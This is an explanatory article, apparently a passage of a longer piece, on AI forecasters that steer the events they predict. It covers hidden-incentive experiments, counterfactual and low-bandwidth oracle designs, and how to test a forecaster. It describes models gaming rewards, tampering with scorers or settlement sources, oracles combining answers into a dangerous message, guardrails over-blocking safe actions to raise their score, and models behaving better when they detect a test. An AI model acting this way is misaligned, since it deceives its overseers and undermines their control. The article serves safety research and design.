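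Several common training methods search in this way. Treutlein and Hudson mention policy gradients, which make a model more likely to repeat answers that scored well, and Q-learning, which estimates the score each answer tends to earn and picks the answer with the highest estimate. A developer can also accidentally introduce such a search by training several versions of a model with different settings and keeping the one with the best total score.

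The expected Brier penalty is only 0.008 lower for a forecast of 80% than for one of 60%, so a search needs a lot of data to discover the advantage. A developer who tried each forecast on separate banks would need about 5,500 banks per forecast for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Steering would be easier to learn where the response to the forecast was stronger or the forecaster had tools.

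The safest training questions are those whose answers can no longer change. Byrnes uses the term "postdictive learning" for training a model to guess something that has already happened but that it hasn't seen. Language models learn this way when they predict the next word of an existing document. A developer can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on questions that were settled last year, and this won't reward the model for influencing those events. The model could still earn rewards by tampering with the stored answers or the program that scores it.

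Acting on a model's guesses without giving it a record of those actions can bring the problem back. In Byrnes's example, people watch a model's guesses about share prices and buy whatever it predicts will rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it predicts a fall. The model's forecasts of a rise then come true more often than its forecasts of a fall, so it gradually stops forecasting falls. Byrnes suggests either not acting on the guesses in ways that affect the model's later data, or giving the model a record of what people did so that it can learn the real cause.

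Even a stop-gradient may lead to a bad fixed point, such as 90% for the bank with three fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a model that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable one. Treutlein and Hudson warn that on new questions a model may pursue a different objective from the one that training rewarded. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more optimistic, arguing that prediction should be the easiest objective to get a model to adopt because it is so simple. But a model that adopted it perfectly could still predict what a dangerous AI would write, if the question led it to expect one.

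### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the clearest early experiments. Its tests are so simple that they would almost certainly show whether a learning method rewarded influence.

In the first test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best honest prediction was zero for both. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first became easier to predict on the next turn. Trained with ordinary gradient descent, the program learned to predict zero for both.

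Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, programs often learned to make the bad prediction for the later gain, even though the scoring formula was the same.

The second test was a game in which an agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but earned it a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the agent to consider only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Basic training passed this test too, while population-based training often failed. Q-learning failed in three of five runs, with the agent still cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the point for having cooperated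 the turn before. This made cooperating look more rewarding than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that another learner receives the benefit of its influence. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

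Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra influence appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. A developer who tests an early version could therefore miss a problem that appears as the system improves.

These were small programs in artificial settings, and the later evidence from language models covers only parts of the problem. The closest result is the confidence reward hacking described earlier, in which models learned to give wrong answers so that their stated confidence looked accurate. The models changed the outcome they were forecasting, but that outcome was whether their own answer was correct, not an event in the world.

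*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from 240 runs with two language models. On short tasks that a separate program checked, neither model exaggerated its success to improve its score. But the tasks were not forecasts, and the experiment could not test longer tasks in which an agent controls its own reporting.

### The counterfactual oracle

If a developer can't rule out that a forecaster is searching for high-scoring answers, they can change the scoring so that the search finds different ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, for example, is a question-answering AI that is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

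The developer first writes a precise question and names a settlement source that a program can check. The oracle submits its answer, and a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the system erases the answer from public view. An automatic scorer keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule. In symbols,

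reward = I × S(answer, outcome),

where I is 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 otherwise. A manipulative answer earns nothing when people read it, because the oracle has already received its zero. When the answer does earn something, there is nobody to manipulate.

Suppose the newspaper uses this design for many banks like the simpler one, with a 1% chance of erasure and the $100 Brier payment, and the chance of a run is 50% if no forecast appears. The oracle's expected payment is then 75 cents for a forecast of 50% and 66 cents for a forecast of 80%.

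| How the newspaper trains the forecaster | Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the best score on published forecasts | 80% | 68% |
| Updates that treat each outcome as given | 60% | 60% |
| Scores only for erased forecasts | 50% | 56% |

The counterfactual oracle's published forecast is wrong by six points because it gives the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast, which is not the chance most readers have in mind. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after an accurate counterfactual prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that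 were erased before anyone read them, but not for published ones.

The counterfactual question of what would happen if nobody read the forecast may be the right one for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A city can learn what it needs to prevent from such a forecast of a flood, but it can't learn whether sandbags would work. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is erased.

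Erasing real answers produces scores slowly and withholds some useful warnings. With a 1% chance of erasing each answer, 100 questions yield one score on average, with a 37% chance of none. The newspaper would need 299 questions for a 95% chance of at least one score, and about 100,000 to collect 1,000 scores. At 50 questions a week, it would receive roughly one score every two weeks. If a flood warning would prevent $10 million of damage, a 1% chance of erasing it costs the city $100,000 on average.

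*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the oracle's internal model of the world, so people can read every real answer. But the oracle's forecasts of what would happen if no one read its answer depend on that model, and the operator has no real cases of erased answers to check them against.

### How other readers and oracles undo the protection

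The protection requires that nobody learns an erased answer before the outcome. If an engineer reads it in a log file and warns a friend at the bank, the forecast has effectively been published to a small audience. The automatic scorer must also be secure. If the oracle has tools that can alter the settlement source, it can get a high score on an erased answer by changing the recorded result.

A second oracle can also defeat the design. Suppose that whenever the newspaper loses one oracle's answer, it asks another to avoid a gap in its coverage. The first oracle is then forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. If that answer is 50%, the chance of a run becomes 56%, so the first oracle does best by forecasting 56%.

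If the newspaper keeps asking identical oracles until one answer isn't erased, every scored forecast is about a world in which people read another oracle's forecast. For the simpler bank, the only consistent answer is still 60%. For the bank with three fixed points, all the oracles could forecast 90% and be right. That forecast would be self-fulfilling, even though no oracle is rewarded for an answer that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. A newspaper can follow that rule itself, but it can't easily stop its competitors from publishing their own oracles' forecasts.

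### Restricting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses its answer from a short list that the operators consider safe. An oracle that can say only yes or no is very unlikely to talk anyone into releasing it. Its reward must depend on the current question alone, or it might give a series of individually harmless answers that together form a dangerous message.

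Combining several oracles creates a similar risk. Suppose operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 different answers. To choose among 1,024 answers, they might ask two oracles for five bits each. The two halves could form a dangerous message that neither oracle could have sent alone. To avoid this, the operators would have to check and score the first half before asking for the second.

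This design does much less to prevent ordinary steering, because people read every answer. If the forecaster is asked whether a bank will suffer a run, a single "yes" could start one. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design for questions where knowing the answer doesn't change which answer is best, and warn against using it for questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely.

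The oracle can still handle some questions that are hard to score. A funder deciding which research project to support could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. But this would also reward the oracle for sabotaging the random project, if it could.

### Scientist AI

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious predictor, called Scientist AI, in a February 2025 paper, "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks". One of its two main parts would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

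Scientist AI is meant to understand the world without having goals of its own. It could help researchers choose experiments, or act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Because it considers several theories, it should also be less likely to be confidently wrong than a system that settles on one.

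The main objection to an AI forecaster without goals is that its answers would still have effects. Its developers would still have to specify whether it should forecast a world in which people read its answer, and what it should do when there are several fixed points, meaning different forecasts that would each be accurate if people read them.

The guardrail has the same problem as the hospital that could score only one of two conditional forecasts. If the guardrail flags an action as dangerous, the other AI doesn't take it, and nobody learns whether the warning was right. If developers kept training the guardrail on the results of the actions it allowed, using a method that searches for the best average score, it could improve its score by blocking every action whose result was hard to predict, including many safe ones. Training on a fixed set of past cases would avoid this incentive, but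 those cases might not resemble the actions a new AI agent proposes.

A user could also turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal and then taking that action. Training that selects for accurate answers could produce either a system without goals or one that pursues accuracy, and developers would need to test the finished system to tell which they had.

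### Testing a forecaster before use

The tester should first measure the accuracy of a copy of the forecaster that has no tools, money or accounts, using questions that have already settled. This gives a baseline for how well it forecasts when it can't affect the answer. The tester can then restore one ability at a time inside a simulation, starting with showing its forecasts to an audience.

For this step, the tester can use an imitation of the simpler bank and tell the forecaster exactly how the simulated depositors respond. The forecaster answers once knowing that nobody will read the forecast and once knowing that the depositors will. A change from 50% to 60% is acceptable, because 60% is the accurate forecast once depositors read it. The warning sign is a gap between the published forecast and the chance it produces, such as a forecast of 80% that produces a 68% chance. The tester should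 also try a bank with several fixed points, since a forecaster that consistently picks the most predictable one may be steering even if its forecasts are always accurate.

Next, the tester can restore the tools. Suppose the forecaster must estimate the chance that a simulated website will go down, and it has a password for taking the site down. The password works in half of the runs, and in the other half the forecaster knows that it doesn't. If the site goes down in 4% of 1,000 runs with a working password and 2% of 1,000 runs without one, the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error and is worth investigating. The tester should also run a forecaster that receives no score, because an agent with a working password may cause some outages by accident.

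Even if the forecaster causes no outages in 300 runs, its true rate of causing them could still be about 1%, or about 100 deliberate outages in 10,000 forecasts.

The tester also needs to vary the stake. By the break-even condition, a forecaster that steers events to gain reward should do so more often when the reward is larger or the action takes fewer resources, whereas the rate of accidental steering should not depend on the reward. The tester could vary the trading budget that the forecaster earns for a good score, or train several small copies with different rewards. Writing in the instructions that accuracy is extremely important would not raise the stake. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats text as an incentive only if it changes what an agent can do or what it receives.

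The tester can then look for a shift towards outcomes that are easy to cause. One set of simulated software projects might be easy to delay and hard to speed up, and another set the reverse. If the forecaster only predicts, the projects should finish on time as often as they do without it. If it interferes, more projects in the first set will finish late and more in the second will finish early, and it will probably predict those outcomes more confidently.

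Researchers have tried parts of this procedure. Krueger and colleagues compared training methods on small programs that could gain by influencing later data, and Hudson tested for steering through a principal's choice. Bansal and colleagues had language models predict the results of experiments that the models also ran, but didn't reward them for accuracy. None of these studies gave a language model tools, a stake in its forecasts and a real choice between predicting an event and causing it. The combined test is still a proposal. A capable model might also recognise the simulation and behave better in it than in real use.

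For that reason, the operator should keep testing after release. Randomly withholding some forecasts, as the counterfactual oracle does, also directly measures how much published forecasts change events. Suppose runs follow 56% of published forecasts and 50% of withheld ones. With 10,000 forecasts and a 1% withholding rate, the six-point difference would be only about 1.2 times its standard error, but at a 10% rate it would be 3.6 times. The operator could use the higher rate for a few months after each major update, on questions where a missing forecast does little harm, and return to the previous version if the difference grows without explanation.
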